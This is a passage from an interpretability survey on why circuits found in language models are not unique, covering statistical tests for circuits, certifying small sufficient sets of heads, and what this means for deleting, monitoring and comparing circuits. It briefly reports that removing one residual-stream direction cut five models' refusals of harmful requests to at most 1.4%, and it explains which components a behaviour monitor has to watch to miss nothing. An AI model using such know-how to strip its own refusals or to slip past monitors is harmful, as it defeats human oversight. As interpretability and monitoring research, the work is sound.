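Bayat Makou and colleagues separate three possible sources of variation: an unstable search, several minimal sets, and several independent pathways in the model. They claim direct evidence only for the first two, but their ablation results also bear on the third. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 copying circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. If the models are monotone, no complete second pathway can lie entirely outside any of these circuits. The complements of the IOI sheaves also fail. The results of both studies are therefore more consistent with alternatives that overlap at some necessary points than with fully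 separate mechanisms.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations with different purposes can coexist. For example, one explanation of a network might describe single neurons and another whole layers. The explanations they counted conflict because they have the same purpose and level of detail but give different algorithms or different locations for the algorithm.

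A pragmatist would say that an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help control it. Méloux and colleagues give an example from a debate about interventions that may work through dormant pathways, which the model doesn't normally use. Critics said that such interventions misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still predicts and controls the model. This is a fair answer if the explanation's use is fixed in advance. But two circuits that give the same predictions on the test prompts can give different ones for unfamiliar inputs or for the effect of deleting a head. A user who cares about those cases has to test them, and may find that only one of the circuits predicts them correctly.

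People who want a unique explanation could ask for stricter causal criteria. Méloux and colleagues point to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. Under this theory, an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any component out.

Stricter criteria eliminate weak candidates. Hadad and colleagues checked circuits for handwritten digits that had passed on sampled inputs, and only 19% stayed close to the network throughout a small region around those inputs. Circuits built to meet this standard averaged about 16 neurons instead of 13, a modest increase. But a stricter test can't single out one of two real copies of the same mechanism, because it either accepts each copy or rejects both and accepts only their union.

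Another proposal is to combine several kinds of evidence, as cognitive neuroscience does. Méloux and colleagues cite a framework for "inner interpretability" that takes this approach, and argue that an explanation is more trustworthy if it passes many different tests. That is right, but passing many tests doesn't make an explanation unique. The tests may also give conflicting results, as they did in "Which Circuit is it?", and researchers then have to decide which test counts for more.

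An early set of such tests came from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
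- Minimality: removing an edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to two circuits written by hand into a model and four that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
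| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

For two of the circuits found in trained models, removing 20% of the edges made little difference. A pass means only that the data didn't reveal a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. The tests don't compare a circuit with its best alternatives. The independence test comes closest, because if a second circuit lay wholly outside the first, the network's scores would still be related to the full model's after the first was removed. But the test can miss an alternative that shares a necessary component with the first circuit, since removing the first would disable both.

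Finally, it may be unreasonable to expect a unique explanation in any science. Méloux and colleagues compare rival circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence isn't enough to choose between the theories. The comparison only partly fits, because two circuits with different heads usually imply different results for some ablation. Researchers can therefore often distinguish them by experiment. If a network contains two working copies of a mechanism, each is sufficient for the behaviour, so the correct explanation includes both, and more evidence would not rule one out.

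### Preferring the smallest set

Choosing the circuit with the fewest components doesn't always identify a single circuit, because several can tie, as in the five-head network at threshold 7. Méloux and colleagues also question why one extra node should be a reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Which circuit is smallest also depends on the researchers' choices. A circuit with few heads may have many edges, and a slightly higher threshold can make another circuit the smallest. More importantly, ordinary training does not reward a network for using the smallest set that could do the job, so a circuit's small size makes it easier to study but is not evidence that the model uses it. The three-edge IOI circuit, for instance, is probably not how GPT-2 small chooses the name.

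### Certifying that some small set suffices

Researchers can firmly establish a weaker claim, that some set of at most k components suffices at a given threshold. He and colleagues certified such claims for attention heads in seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using the same swapping test as in their GPT-2 experiments. The tasks were IOI, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions.

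The procedure goes as follows:

1. Search the model for promising sets of heads and estimate their success rates on a pilot sample.
2. Register the claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of trials.
3. Draw new prompt pairs one at a time, perform the swap and update a score for the evidence.
4. Stop and certify the claim when the score reaches 20.
5. Check the certified set on another independent sample.

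The score works like a series of bets. In one bet for a threshold of 90%, each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure halves it. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. A score of this kind that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the experiment runs. With this bet alone, the score for a set that never failed would reach 20 after 56 swaps.

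A weighted average of the candidates' scores obeys the same limit, so researchers can consider many sets without raising the error rate. In the GPT-2 models, testing every candidate on the same 100 prompts and taking the best result instead led to a false claim 38% of the time when the threshold was half a percentage point above the best set's true rate. With 2,000 prompts, it still led to a false claim 16% of the time.

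He and colleagues ran 223 audits and certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. Every certified set also passed on the independent sample. The three uncertified claims may still be true.

None of this shows whether the set is unique, because one successful set is enough to prove that some set works. Two groups could certify the same claim with completely different sets. He and colleagues also certified that no smaller set works in some models, which gives the exact minimum size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task, but several sets can have that size.

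Proving that a smallest sufficient set is unique at its size would require ruling out every other set of that size. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the minimum is two heads, and the model's 336 heads form 56,280 pairs. Ruling out every pair in this model on two other tasks took about 113,000 swaps, so proving uniqueness may be feasible here. If the minimum were three heads, there would be about 6.3 million sets. Even if the smallest set were unique, larger minimal sets could still exist.

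### Deleting, monitoring and comparing circuits

Deleting the circuit that researchers found for a behaviour removes the behaviour only if the rest of the network can't produce it, that is, if the circuit is a blocking set. A sufficient circuit may not be one. In the five-head network at threshold 7, {a, b} is sufficient, but deleting any two heads fails to remove the behaviour, while deleting a, d and e removes it.

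Deletion did work for the copying circuits in Pythia, but those circuits contained about 3% to 31% of the edges, and removing that much may damage other abilities. At threshold 12 in the five-head network, deleting head a alone would be enough. The ablation in the test should also match the planned deletion, because a deployed model has no corrupted prompt to take replacement values from.

Developers can test the effect of removing part of a model without first finding a sufficient circuit. He et al. removed one direction (a fixed pattern of activation) from the residual stream of five models that had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Afterwards, each model refused at most 1.4%. Some behaviours can therefore be disabled at a single point, but a test of sufficiency isn't the way to find it.

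Monitoring has the same requirement. At threshold 7, an alarm that watches only {a, b} would miss the behaviour when c, d and e produce it. To catch every occurrence in a monotone network, the alarm has to watch a blocking set, so that at least one monitored component is working whenever the behaviour occurs. At threshold 12, watching head a would be enough. Real components are rarely just on or off, and one that the model needs for every task would raise the alarm all the time. A useful monitor therefore also needs components fairly specific to the behaviour.

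Comparing circuits across models requires a baseline for how much circuits vary within one model. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same task and word frequency have an average overlap of only 0.385. If circuits from two versions of a model overlap by 0.37, the versions may still do the task the same way. Researchers should first measure the variation within each version, then exchange prompts or compare the components' functions.

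Pooling results from models of different sizes can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between circuit size and the share of edges common to all conditions when they pooled results from their five models, but the average correlation within single models was 0.01.

The size of the smallest sufficient set of heads is in one respect a better basis for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on which set a search returned. He et al. certified that factual recall takes exactly two heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and exactly three in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. The number does depend on the threshold and the type of intervention, so these have to match across models.

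### What a report of a circuit should state

A reader should be able to tell from a report which claim the researchers are making and how hard they looked for alternatives. That requires at least the following:

- the prompts, the metric, the threshold and the ablation method;
- the units (heads, neurons or edges), whether each head has one input or three, and which parts of the network stayed intact;
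- whether the test kept only the selected edges or all the outgoing edges of the selected components;
- the search method, its settings, the order in which it tried components and the number of runs;
- the overlap between runs, and the score of the shared components by themselves;
- the score of the network without the circuit;
- the type of minimality the researchers checked, and whether they looked for other circuits.

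Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs on separately drawn prompts, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. They suggest keeping the edges that most runs select. This rule can drop interchangeable edges, so researchers should test the resulting set like any other circuit.

A short version for Wang and colleagues' circuit might read: "When all MLP blocks are left intact and the other heads are mean-ablated, a set of 26 heads keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI prompts from 15 templates. A subset of 13 of these heads keeps more. The model retains 95% of its logit difference without the three name movers, so some other sufficient sets contain none of them."
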